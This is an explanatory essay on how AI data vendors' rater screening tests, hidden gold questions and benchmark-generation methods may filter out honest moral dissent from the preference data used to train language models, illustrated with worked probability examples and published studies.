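# How data vendors' quality control and rater pay filter the moral judgments used to train AI models

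## What data vendors sell and where moral judgments enter

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn from huge amounts of text that people wrote for other purposes. Developers then train them further on judgments that people are paid to make about which of two answers is better, whether an answer is harmful, and what a good answer would look like. These people are raters, though companies also call them annotators, labelers, taskers or contributors. Developers often leave the recruiting to data vendors, companies that find, test and pay raters and sell their work. The developer is the vendor's client and usually sets the rules.

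Some of these judgments have an answer that anyone can check, such as whether a sum is right. Others are moral judgments, such as whether a chatbot should help with a risky request or take a side in a family quarrel. These depend on values, and careful people disagree about them. Vendors run quality control because some raters click at random to collect the money. A rater who reads closely and disagrees can fail the same checks, and if the vendor removes both, the client trains its model on a narrower range of moral opinion than the raters held.

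### From a comparison to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is still one of the clearest public accounts of the process. It describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the vendor Scale AI. The contractors wrote ideal answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate those answers.

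Next, the raters ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to a prompt. A ranking breaks down into preference comparisons, which are judgments of which of two answers is better. Each comparison is a data point, so one person's ranking for one prompt supplies six data points if there are four answers and 36 if there are nine.

OpenAI used the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, training adjusts the reward model to make this quantity small, on average, over all the comparisons:

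loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here y_w is the answer the rater preferred, y_l is the other answer, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts the gap between their scores into a predicted probability that a rater will prefer y_w. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73 percent chance, and a gap of 2 about 88 percent. The formula does not include the rater's reasons for preferring y_w.

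In the last step, the language model answers about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to raise its scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting version. No human labels are used in this step, so the raters' opinions affect the model here only through the scores.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their method aligns a model with "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the raters and OpenAI's own researchers. Raters agreed with each other on 72.6 percent of comparisons, so on more than a quarter of them, two people with the same instructions would have pushed the model in opposite directions.

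Many developers now also buy rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for grading an answer. An AI grader, a language model used in place of the rater, can apply them. Developers still buy preferences. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which ConductAtlas excerpts, Anthropic says it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing".

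### The vendors and their clients

Scale AI, founded in 2016, recruits raters under other names. According to the investment research firm Contrary Research, it built Remotasks to label images for computer vision and Outlier for language models. Surge AI, founded by Edwin Chen in 2020, sells mainly to the leading AI developers and finds its raters through a subsidiary, DataAnnotation.tech, whose site never mentions Surge. Contrary Research puts Surge's workforce at more than a million gig workers in 50 countries. In August 2026, DataAnnotation.tech advertised $25 to $50 an hour for general work. Surge charges far more than its competitors and markets itself on quality, so its filters are a large part of the product. Appen, an older Australian company, runs a platform where clients post tasks for scattered workers. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* describes Appen workers watching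 their screens without a break because tasks appear unpredictably and go to whoever claims them first.

In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49 percent non-voting stake in Scale AI and hired away its chief executive. Contrary Research reports that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI then ended their contracts with Scale. The break may have been partial or temporary, because Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, still lists OpenAI and Google among the labs that Scale's frontier data team works for. Scale cut dozens of jobs from that team in December 2026 as it turned toward businesses and government.

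Surge and a younger vendor, Mercor, picked up much of the business. Mercor started as a hiring platform and now pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), or a little over $130 each. It depends on very few buyers, with about 91 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 coming from developers of foundation models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information.

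Surge is in a similar position. Meta spent $150 million with it in 2024, Google's contract grew past $100 million a year, and OpenAI dropped it in 2025. Clients can easily switch vendors or label data themselves. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta drafted its own engineers to label data. Vendors therefore have a strong incentive to deliver labels that match what the client expects.

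Raters often do not know who the client is. Katya, a pseudonymous Mercor worker in 凤凰网's 2026 feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, wrote sample questions for a chatbot, then ideal answers, then long lists of criteria for what made an answer ideal. Her managers spoke only of "the client". OpenAI's researchers had 40 raters and could answer their questions about the instructions in a shared chat room. A rater separated from the developer by several companies would probably find it harder to learn what a rule was meant to cover.

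### Which tasks carry moral content

Moral judgments enter most plainly through harm flags. On the InstructGPT rating form, raters gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 7, then marked whether descriptions such as "Gives harmful advice", "Denigrates a protected class" and "Expresses moral judgment" applied. An earlier version asked whether an answer was potentially harmful, but OpenAI dropped that question because raters had to speculate too much about how someone would use the text. OpenAI also decided which values took priority when they conflicted. Raters put helpfulness first when they produced training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the same rater could correctly give the same answer opposite verdicts in the two settings.

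Deciding when a chatbot should refuse requires finer distinctions. Futurism, relaying a report in the magazine Inc., describes a Surge safety rulebook (written labeling instructions with worked cases). Under its guidelines, a chatbot should refuse to write an essay claiming that all gay people push an agenda, but may tell a joke about gay people if the joke is not insulting. It should not tell a user how to break into an office building, but may explain in general terms how intruders avoid security. Surge told Inc. that the document was several years old and purely for internal research, while Futurism dates its last update to July 2024. The document is therefore weak evidence of the rules any client's raters follow now, but it shows how many moral distinctions such a rulebook has to include. Meta's rulebook on acceptable chatbot behavior ran to more than 200 pages and covered both staff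 and contractors, according to the Reuters report that Willison (2025) quotes in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*.

Vendors sometimes write their own rules. Surge gave workers who were fine-tuning Claude a spreadsheet of websites to use, such as Harvard and Bloomberg, and websites to avoid, such as Reddit and The New York Times. Anthropic said the vendor had made the list without its involvement, according to beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI*. So a view that reaches the model may come from the vendor rather than the raters or the client.

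Moral judgments are less visible when raters rank advice or write ideal answers, because nobody labels these tasks as ethical. When a user asks for help with a sick relative or an unfaithful friend, the rater who ranks the replies or writes the ideal answer decides how blunt the chatbot should be and whose interests it should weigh.

### The care-home question

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it is wrong to move an aging parent into a care home against the parent's wishes. Answer A takes a position and argues for it. Answer B lists considerations, such as the parent's safety and independence and the strain on the family, and suggests talking to a professional. B is a hedged answer, meaning one that lists considerations or refers the user elsewhere without taking a position. The client has decided that B is better, so B is the gold answer, the one fixed in advance as correct. Many thoughtful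 people would still choose A, which makes this a contested item.

One rater may pick A after skimming both answers or reading neither. Another may misread the rulebook, for instance by applying a page about giving direct answers to a case the client meant to exclude. A third may read everything carefully and understand the rule but, unlike the other two, honestly disagree with it, believing that someone facing this decision deserves a straight answer.

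The three look identical in the vendor's records, because each appears as one rater answering A on an item whose gold answer is B. A written reason would help separate them, but vendors do not always collect one. Even the rule the rater had in mind usually goes unrecorded. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) notes that in data labeling generally, raters do not keep track of the guidelines they rely on, so the link between rule and label is lost.

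Suppose 100 raters judge the item: 20 are spam raters, who click at random without doing the task, 5 misread the rulebook, 15 honestly disagree with the client and 60 agree. About 10 of the spam raters choose A, along with the 5 and the 15, so 30 raters miss the gold answer. If the vendor drops all 30, measured accuracy rises from 70 to 100 percent, but the vendor has removed every honest dissenter and only half of the spam raters. Over many items with clear answers, the pattern would reverse, because spam raters would keep failing and dissenters would not. Whether scoring mainly removes spam raters or dissenters therefore depends largely on which items the vendor uses.

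### Applying a rule or giving a view

Whether the 15 dissenters did anything wrong depends on what the vendor asked them to do. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of labeling in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021). In prescriptive labeling, raters apply one belief, spelled out in the rulebook, and set aside their own. In descriptive labeling, raters give their own view, and the result works like a survey. If the care-home case is prescriptive, raters must choose the answer the rulebook favors, and even a careful rater who answers A has made a mistake. If it is descriptive, raters choose the answer they think is better, and there is no gold answer to check them against.

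To test how much the wording matters, Röttger and colleagues randomly split 60 raters into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The second said whether it met the criteria for hate speech, using a detailed rulebook. The third answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition.

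| What the raters received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Question about their own feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Question about criteria, detailed rulebook | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Question about criteria, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The detailed rulebook accounts for nearly all of the difference in agreement, because raters given a short definition disagreed as much as those who gave their own view. The experiment was small and covered one kind of content, and it is harder to write rules for advice about a parent than for slurs. But since raters were assigned to groups at random, those with the rulebook presumably held opinions as varied as everyone else's. High agreement in a vendor's data can mean that raters followed the same instructions well, so it is poor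 evidence that they share a moral view.

The two paradigms also call for different responses to disagreement. A prescriptive scheme treats it as an error to fix, either in the rater's work or in the rulebook. Under a descriptive scheme, disagreement may be what the client wanted to learn about, although carelessness can produce it too. Röttger and colleagues think both schemes are legitimate. They object mainly to projects that don't choose between them, because the resulting data is neither a survey of opinion nor a consistent application of one rule. Preference comparisons can easily produce such data. OpenAI's raters followed its instructions but also used "their best judgment", so a rater who picks A on the care-home question could be relying on their own judgment.

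A developer may reasonably choose the prescriptive approach because it wants its chatbot to behave consistently. Röttger and colleagues also point out that people can challenge a written rule in a way they can't challenge a crowd's unspoken leanings. But they have to be able to read the rule first, and Meta's rulebook reached the public through a leak.

### The filters in order

Vendors differ in which checks they use and publish little about them, but a judgment on the care-home question would typically meet them in roughly this order:

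1. A screening test decides who may work on the project at all. DataAnnotation's tests imitate the paid task.
2. Pay and time limits act while the rater is deciding. Remotasks has shown its workers a countdown, and an unfinished task goes back to the pool for someone else.
3. Hidden test questions, items with gold answers mixed in among ordinary work, give each rater a running score.
4. Statistical filters look for raters whose agreement rate, the share of items on which they match other raters or the gold answer, is low. Some filters discard the item instead.
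5. A reviewer, a second worker with authority over the first, can change or reject the label.
6. The client accepts or refuses the delivery. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, gives six weeks as a typical contract for preference data. Whatever disagreement is left then goes into the reward model, which has one number to express it.

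## Screening tests that admit raters who already agree with the client

People who fail a screening test contribute no labels, so a client that later wants to know how raters disagreed about the care-home question can look only at those who passed. Vendors publish little about their tests. The most detailed public accounts come from two of their clients, OpenAI and Meta, which explained how they chose raters for models they released in 2022 and 2023.

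### How OpenAI chose its raters

OpenAI wanted people who could spot and handle sensitive material. Ouyang and colleagues list four criteria:

1. Agreement on sensitive speech. The researchers collected prompts and answers and marked which were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings because they were toxic, sexual, violent, judgmental, political and so on. Candidates marked the same texts, and OpenAI measured how often they matched.
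2. Agreement on rankings. Candidates ranked several model answers to a prompt by overall quality, and OpenAI compared their rankings with its researchers' own.
3. Writing. Candidates answered a few sensitive prompts that called for nuance, and the researchers scored each answer from 1 to 7.
4. Self-assessment. OpenAI asked, "For what topics or cultural groups are you comfortable identifying sensitive speech?" It could not legally hire by demographic group, but it wanted a team that could cover many groups between them.

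The soft cutoffs were 75 percent agreement on both the sensitive-speech labels and the rankings, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for writing. OpenAI used its judgment to make the final choice from anonymized results.

Candidates can meet the first criterion without sharing the researchers' moral views. Someone who finds a crude joke harmless can still see that it would upset people. But to rank answers by overall quality, a candidate has to decide whether a good answer takes a side. A candidate who put Answer A first on the care-home question would get a lower agreement score if the researchers preferred B.

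Agreeing with OpenAI's researchers 75 percent of the time was also a demanding standard for rankings. The raters OpenAI hired later agreed with each other slightly less often than that, and in an earlier project on summarizing text, researchers agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose, but candidates apparently had to agree with OpenAI's researchers about as often as researchers agree with one another.

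The raters who passed came from many countries. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly 90 percent had a university degree. All 19 found the instructions clear and were glad they had done the work. But OpenAI surveyed only people it had hired, and the published results cover demographics and job satisfaction, not moral or political opinions. Raters from several continents can still share the client's view on contested items if the screening test selected them for it.

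Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that whether screening raters for agreement is a problem depends on what the raters are for. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training process that produced InstructGPT.) Raters may extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time to decide, supply independent evidence (for instance, about what a community finds offensive), or have some authority of their own because they represent the public. Coyne reads OpenAI's screening mainly as extension, and on that view it makes sense to drop people who diverge too much. If a developer wants to learn the community's standards, removing people who disagree with its researchers defeats the purpose.

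### Meta's stricter version

*Llama 2* (2023) describes four tests that Meta gave its candidates. The first was a 50-minute test of grammar, reading and writing. The second had 42 questions covering sensitive topics, answer ranking and answer writing. Candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80 percent of the answers and score 4 out of 5 on the written examples. The third had 31 questions about the quality of answers, which Meta's team members also answered. Candidates passed if they agreed with the team's preferences on at least 27 questions, or 87 percent. In the last test, they wrote answers to at least six prompts and needed an average score above 4.

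The third test probably selected more strongly for like-minded raters than the second. Candidates can apply a written criterion without believing in it, but they will find it harder to match strangers' preferences that they don't share.

The right answers also depend on the client. Meta told its raters to put harmlessness above helpfulness when a prompt could lead to a problematic answer, the reverse of OpenAI's rule for training data. Elon Musk's company xAI told raters in onboarding documents to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", according to a Business Insider investigation cited by CBS News. It also told them that its chatbot, Grok, should not claim that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not. A rater trained on that rule might reject the hedged answer to the care-home question, so a candidate who gave the same answers on two companies' tests could pass only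 one.

### Screening in 2025 and 2026

Some recent projects still make agreement a condition of entry. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, reports that outside raters first passed a task-based qualification. All raters then went through calibration, and only those who agreed with expert labels often enough began live work. The project credits this process with helping to produce high agreement among its raters, a result to be expected whether the process taught people the rules or removed those who saw things differently.

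A pass mark doesn't always remove anyone. For *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), raters labeled the sentiment of comments about Bangladesh's July uprising, which people could easily disagree about for political reasons. Candidates had to score at least 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, which is like Fleiss' kappa but compares two sets of labels. All 14 passed, with scores from 0.66 to 0.81.

Commercial vendors also screen for credentials and expertise. To join Mercor, Katya did an AI interview about her résumé, signed a contract and went through a background check, 凤凰网 reports. When that project ended, Mercor offered her another, which included judging whether a chatbot's tone was appropriate. The onboarding call was 45 minutes after she signed. In September 2025, xAI gave its existing raters overnight tests in areas such as coding, finance and medicine, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon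 Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. The next night it began dismissing generalists because it wanted more specialists. A finance test doesn't measure moral views, but it can still change the mix of views in the pool if the people who pass hold different views from those who fail.

It is hard to tell how common agreement tests are. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found no clear description of quality checks for about half of them. It found reports of rater testing for only 12, and some of those tests took place during the work rather than before it.

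### How a pass mark changes the pool

A calculation shows how much a test could matter. Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 800 are mainstream raters and 200 are honest dissenters. The test has 20 items with two possible answers each, and 8 of the items are contested. Mainstream raters match the gold answer 90 percent of the time on every item. Dissenters also match it 90 percent of the time on the 12 clear items, but only 30 percent of the time on the contested ones. Applicants need at least 15 matches to pass.

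On average, a mainstream rater scores 18 and a dissenter scores 12 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.3 = 13.2. Luck moves individual scores up and down, so some dissenters pass. If each item is independent of the others, a mainstream rater's chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) × 0.9^k × 0.1^(20−k), summed from k = 15 to 20,

which comes to about 99 percent. Here C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k items the rater gets right. For a dissenter, the calculation adds up every combination that reaches 15, such as all 12 clear items and at least 3 contested ones. The total is about 21 percent.

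So about 791 mainstream raters pass and 43 dissenters do. Dissenters made up 20 percent of the applicants but are only about 5 percent of the people hired. The effect shrinks quickly if clear items replace contested ones:

| Contested items out of 20 | Dissenters who pass | Dissenters' share of the new pool |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 21% | 5% |
| 6 | 48% | 11% |
| 4 | 78% | 16% |
| 2 | 94% | 19% |
| 0 | 99% | 20% |

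A rater who clicks at random has about a 2 percent chance of passing in every row, because random clicks match half the gold answers whether the items are clear or contested. A vendor that replaced the contested items with clear ones would therefore catch just as many random clickers, and would keep the raters who disagree with the gold answers on contested items.

Raising the pass mark also screens out more dissenters. With 8 contested items, raising it from 15 to 16 cuts the dissenters' pass rate to about 8 percent and their share of the pool to 2 percent, while 96 percent of mainstream raters still pass. Meta required 27 out of 31 on its third test. If only 4 of those questions were contested, then under the same assumptions 81 percent of mainstream raters and 30 percent of dissenters would pass, and the dissenters' share would fall from 20 percent to between 8 and 9 percent. Meta has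 not said how many of its questions were contested.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), a theoretical paper on monitoring raters, shows that a pass mark for average agreement with an expert is the best test of a rater's quality when a company knows only whether each label matched the expert's. But the paper treats differences in raters' preferences as a basic difficulty for monitoring.

The weakest assumption in the example is that dissenters match the gold answer on 30 percent of contested items. That figure assumes they answer with their own opinion, but a candidate who wants the job may give the answer the client seems to want. If dissenters set their own view aside on half of the contested items, their match rate would rise to 60 percent. About 75 percent of them would then pass, and they would make up 16 percent of the pool. A clear rulebook could have a similar effect. But dissenters who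 got in this way might keep suppressing their views once the paid work began.

### The raters OpenAI did not screen

OpenAI also hired a second group of raters from the same vendors without giving them the screening test. These held-out raters produced no training data, and OpenAI used them to check whether its models suited people who had not helped to train them. Ouyang and colleagues found that the held-out raters agreed with each other 77.3 percent of the time (± 1.3 points), compared with 72.6 percent (± 1.5) for the screened raters. If screening had greatly narrowed the range of opinion, the screened raters should have had the higher rate of agreement. Both groups preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate.

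This is evidence against a strong effect on ordinary requests, but it is much weaker evidence about moral ones. Only 1.1 percent of the prompts used to train the reward model asked for a moral judgment, and 6.9 percent had sensitive content. Even if screening had raised agreement on the moral prompts by 40 points, overall agreement would have risen by less than half a point, well inside the margin of error. A 20-point effect on all the sensitive prompts would have added only about 1.4 points.

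The comparison also measures how often raters agreed with each other, whereas the screening test selected people who agreed with OpenAI's researchers. The unscreened raters could have agreed with each other while disagreeing with the researchers on some kinds of question. They may also have had easier answers to compare, which could explain why they agreed with each other more often than the screened raters did.

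OpenAI ran another check by splitting its raters into five groups and training reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted the preferences of raters in the excluded group 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for raters in the groups they were trained on. The small gap suggests that none of the groups had very unusual preferences. But the raters in all five groups had probably passed the screening test, in which case the check cannot show what the rejected candidates would have preferred.

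A small German study, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), is more informative about contested material. Researchers recruited eight people to label hate speech on TikTok and kept six after a qualification stage that included a 50-item test. Those six agreed on more than 90 percent of clear-cut items, but pairs of them agreed only 56 to 69 percent of the time on contested topics. Raters who passed the screening therefore still disagreed often, although the two people who left might have added more disagreement.

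In an early project, Anthropic did not test whether raters agreed with its researchers before admitting them. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explains that the company spot-checked raters' writing instead, guessing that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge its answers well. Its raters agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63 percent of the time. If the tasks had been comparable, the average rater would have missed OpenAI's 75 percent cutoff. Anthropic called this agreement poor but hoped that varied data would be as useful as a smaller, more heavily filtered set. The pool was still narrow, since about 20 raters supplied roughly 80 percent of the data when Anthropic made its selection.

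### What a good test can find

Some people miss a gold answer on a sensitive item without having any moral objection to it. They may not know that a word is a slur, or may not recognize a coded insult. They will approve harmful answers in good faith, and a test can identify them before their labels reach a model. This is the best argument for OpenAI's approach, which was meant to find people who were good at noticing harm and sensitive to what different groups prefer.

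Inexperienced raters can also mistake harmless text for hate speech. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of slurs reclaimed by the groups they target, cites earlier work in which amateurs labeled more text as hate speech than experts did, even after both had training. A useful screening test would therefore include harmless uses of alarming words as well as real abuse.

Another option is to recruit raters for their relevant experience instead of their agreement with a researcher's labels. For *ModelCitizens* (2025), researchers recruited 828 raters in the United States and focused on eight identity groups that often face abuse online. They asked whether each post would be toxic to the group it was about, and they could compare answers from inside and outside that group. Members of a group often disagree about reclaimed slurs, as *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* stresses, so this approach doesn't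 produce a single correct answer.

OpenAI's test combined the two approaches awkwardly. OpenAI asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could identify, then scored their labels against those of its own researchers. Coyne considers this a minor case of a process defeating its own purpose. If a candidate recognized a slur that the researchers had missed, OpenAI would have scored that label as a mistake.

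## Hidden test questions and who writes their answers

Raters who pass the screening test still face hidden test questions during the paid work. A rater who misses too many can lose the job and have their earlier labels discarded, so disagreeing with a few gold answers (the answers marked as correct) can erase hundreds of a rater's judgments. On Appen's platform, the client normally writes the gold answers. Scale AI has patented a method that produces them from the labels of raters who scored well in the past.

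### Appen's quiz mode and work mode

Job owners are the people who set up work on Appen's platform, usually on a client's behalf. According to Appen's *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow*, an owner picks some items from the job's own data, enters the correct answer to each and gives a reason. Raters answer a set of these test questions before they start, in quiz mode, and then get more of them mixed in with the ordinary items, in work mode. The same minimum accuracy applies in both modes. Sama, another vendor, says clients often use such test questions, known as gold tasks, to communicate what they expect.

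According to Appen's *Quality Management*, a lesson on an older version of the platform, each page of work holds 5 to 10 items, one of which is a test question, and raters don't know which. If a rater's accuracy drops below the minimum at any point, Appen removes the rater, excludes all of that person's judgments from the final data and has someone with a higher score redo the work.

Suppose each page has ten items, one of them a test question, and the minimum score is 80 percent. A rater who has finished 40 pages and missed eight test questions is exactly at the limit. A ninth miss on page 41 lowers the score to 78 percent, and all 369 of the rater's ordinary judgments are discarded, including those on items that nobody would dispute. Early misses are riskier than late ones, since two misses leave a score of 75 percent after eight test questions but 95 percent after 40.

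Hidden test questions work well against spam raters, because someone who clicks at random between two options will seldom last ten pages. Honest dissenters who fail on contested questions are worse off than if they had failed a screening test, because they lose work they have already done.

Owners have more discretion in the current version. Appen's *Quality Flow Test Questions* (2024), a product announcement, says that the platform notifies the job manager when a rater falls below the minimum, and the manager decides whether to keep the rater or remove both the rater and their work. According to Appen, a low score may mean that the rater is unfocused or inconsistent, the test question is wrong, or the instructions are unclear. Appen doesn't claim that this list is complete, but it omits the possibility that the rater understood the instructions and disagreed with the answer.

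The same announcement recommends test questions for comparing the outputs of AI models. The client marks the expected "best answers" in advance, and raters' consistency in choosing them "will demonstrate their trustworthiness". A rater who thought for a long time and then picked Answer A on the care-home question would count as less trustworthy by this measure.

Test questions also teach raters, who normally see the correct answer and the owner's reason for it after a miss. Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* advises owners to refer directly to the instructions and explain why the other answers are wrong. This helps raters who misread the instructions, but it also shows raters who honestly disagree which answer the client wants, and they have a reason to give it next time.

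Owners can turn this feedback off with a setting called "Hide Answer", which Appen suggests for owners who worry that raters are sharing test questions. Raters then never find out which questions were tests, so they presumably can't contest them.

### Questions that raters miss or contest

When the answers are visible, raters can mark a test question as unfair or incorrect and explain why. Owners see the share of raters who missed each question, the share who contested it and any reasons they gave. Those reasons could help an owner tell a rater who disagreed from one who clicked without reading.

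An owner who doubts a question can change its answer or disable it. Appen then updates the scores of everyone who missed it, and raters who had failed because of it can return to work. Owners who are satisfied with a question can instead click "Pass Review", which marks it as valid however many people miss it.

Appen's *How to: Monitoring Test Questions* gives an example of a bad gold answer. An owner had marked the sentiment of a tweet as "Neutral", but every rater chose "Negative". Appen says the owner should correct the answer. In another example, every rater reported that a tweet had 11 likes, and Appen suggests that the tweet had gained some since the owner wrote the question.

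Nobody agreed with the gold answer in either case, so the owner's mistake was easy to spot. A mistake in the care-home question would be harder to spot. In the earlier example with 100 raters, 30 missed the gold answer, and only half of those were honest dissenters. The owner would see that 70 percent of raters got the question right, which could also happen with a fair but difficult question. Appen says it automatically pauses a job if "too many people" miss and contest its test questions, but it doesn't give a figure. The 15 percent who honestly disagreed may well be too few to trigger the pause.

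Appen advises owners who are sure their gold answers are right to clarify the instructions, rephrase the questions and add better examples. The advice is based on the assumption that raters miss test questions because they are confused, which makes sense for what Röttger and colleagues call prescriptive labeling, where everyone applies the same rule. Clearer instructions may also lead raters who disagree with the gold answers to give them anyway, without necessarily changing their opinions.

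For questions with "a degree of subjectivity", Appen recommends accepting several answers. One rater might call a tweet "Slightly Positive" and another "Highly Positive", so the owner accepts both. This works when reasonable people differ by a step on a scale. If the scale has five steps, accepting two of them raises a random clicker's chance of passing from 20 to 40 percent, which is still low enough to catch them over a series of questions. The care-home question has only two options, so accepting both would protect the dissenters but let random clickers pass every time.

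Appen tests raters only on the fields for which the owner has supplied an answer. An owner could therefore avoid the problem by asking both which reply is better and which reply suggests talking to a professional, but supplying an answer only for the second question. This would catch raters who hadn't read the replies without penalizing anyone's preference.

Leaving contested items out of the test set is simpler, but Appen also advises that test questions be indistinguishable from the rest of the data. In a job that consists mostly of moral dilemmas, test questions with obvious answers would stand out.

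### How Scale AI's patent produces gold answers

Writing gold answers by hand is slow. Appen recommends 50 to 100 test questions per job. Raters see each question only once, so a small set also limits how much work each person can do. *Automatic Benchmarking of Labeling Tasks* (Herman, Bubna and colleagues, 2022), a patent that Scale AI filed in December 2019, describes a way to get gold answers from labels that raters have already produced. Justia's *Patents by Inventor Liren Tu* lists a continuation granted in January 2025.

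The patent calls a gold answer a benchmark. The process runs as follows:

1. Collect labels for an item from raters with a strong record on that type of task. The vendor can also draw some or all of the labels from a random selection of raters.
2. Drop the outliers. For labels that vary along a scale, this can mean keeping those between the 25th and 75th percentiles, or those nearest the center of a cluster.
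3. Merge the remaining labels into a benchmark. If raters drew boxes around a chair in a photograph, the area that all the boxes share sets an inner boundary, and the area that any of them covers sets an outer one. A new box is correct if it falls between the two. For categories of text, the benchmark is the most frequent label, and the vendor can require it to pass a threshold such as 80 percent of all labels.
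4. Score other raters against the benchmark. With categories, an exact match earns 1, a partial match earns something between 0 and 1, and a miss earns 0. Recent scores can count for more than old ones.
5. Adjust each rater's future work. People with low scores get training examples and, if they don't improve, fewer tasks of that type. New raters have to do well on a series of benchmarks before they see real data.

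The patent is mostly about images. Its legal claims cover shapes that raters draw, and text appears only in short examples, such as sorting descriptions of events into categories. A patent also doesn't prove that a company uses the method.

The scores from step 4 determine who supplies the labels in step 1 the next time, so raters who agreed with earlier benchmarks define later ones. This is sensible for the chair, because people who have drawn accurate boxes before will probably do it again, and the chair has real edges that limit how far the group can drift.

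Relying on the best-performing raters can correct a mistake that most people make. Surge AI's *The Pitfalls of Inter-Rater Reliability in Data Labeling and Machine Learning* describes a puzzle in which Jack is looking at Anne and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Surge says 80 percent of people answer that it is impossible to tell, but the answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried, and if she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her. A majority vote would produce the wrong gold answer, while raters with a good record on logic would be more likely to get it right.

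An answer to the care-home question can't be checked against an object's edges or a proof, so a rater's record on similar questions partly measures how often the rater has agreed with the people who defined the earlier benchmarks.

### The care-home question in two rounds

In an example of this loop, a vendor has 20 raters in the same proportions as before. Twelve prefer the hedged Answer B, three honestly prefer the direct Answer A, one misreads the rule and picks A, and four click at random, two for each answer. The vendor has no records yet, so it uses everyone's labels. B gets 14 of the 20 and becomes the benchmark.

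The vendor does the same for nine more items, of which three are contested in the same way and six are clear. For simplicity, we assume that nobody makes other mistakes.

In the second round, a user asks whether to take the car keys away from a father who has become a bad driver. A is again direct and B is hedged.

| Raters | Number | Score on the first ten items | Choice in the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
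| Prefer the hedged answer | 12 | 10 | All B |
| Misread the rule once | 1 | 9 | B |
| Honest dissenters | 3 | 6 | All A |
| Random clickers | 4 | About 5 | 2 A, 2 B |

B now gets 15 of the 20 labels, or 75 percent, which is below the patent's example threshold of 80 percent. But when an item has no consensus, Herman and colleagues' system compares raters with high scores to raters with low ones. If the high scorers agree with each other and the low scorers don't, the system treats the item as difficult rather than ambiguous and uses the high scorers' answer as the benchmark.

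Here all 13 raters with scores of 9 or 10 chose B, while the other seven split five to two. B becomes the gold answer, and the system marks the three dissenters down for failing a hard question. Although the dissenters have not changed their minds, the share of relevant raters who support the gold answer has risen from 70 to 100 percent.

If the vendor then gives all seven low scorers half as many family questions, the dissenters' share of the labels falls from 15 to about 9 percent. Removing the random clickers before the second round wouldn't have protected the dissenters, because B would have had 13 of the 16 remaining labels, or 81 percent, and passed the threshold immediately.

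The patent includes safeguards. When labels split, the benchmark can include every answer that passes a chosen minimum. A minimum of 25 percent would have made A acceptable in the first round. The system also flags a benchmark for human review if a large proportion of raters miss it, and the reviewer can disable it as ambiguous and cancel the scores. But the reviewer's screen can show whether high scorers agreed while low scorers split, which in this example would make the gold answer look right.

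The loop's strength depends on whether the same people keep dissenting. If different raters disagreed with the majority on different questions, everyone would lose a few points and no group would fall behind. The raters who could lose the most points are those with a consistent outlook that most of their colleagues don't share.

### Hidden benchmarks for GPT-2

Scale had already used hidden benchmarks on subjective preferences when it filed the patent. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-2 on judgments from Scale's raters. The raters saw four texts at a time and picked the best one, for example the happiest continuation of a story or the most useful summary of a Reddit post.

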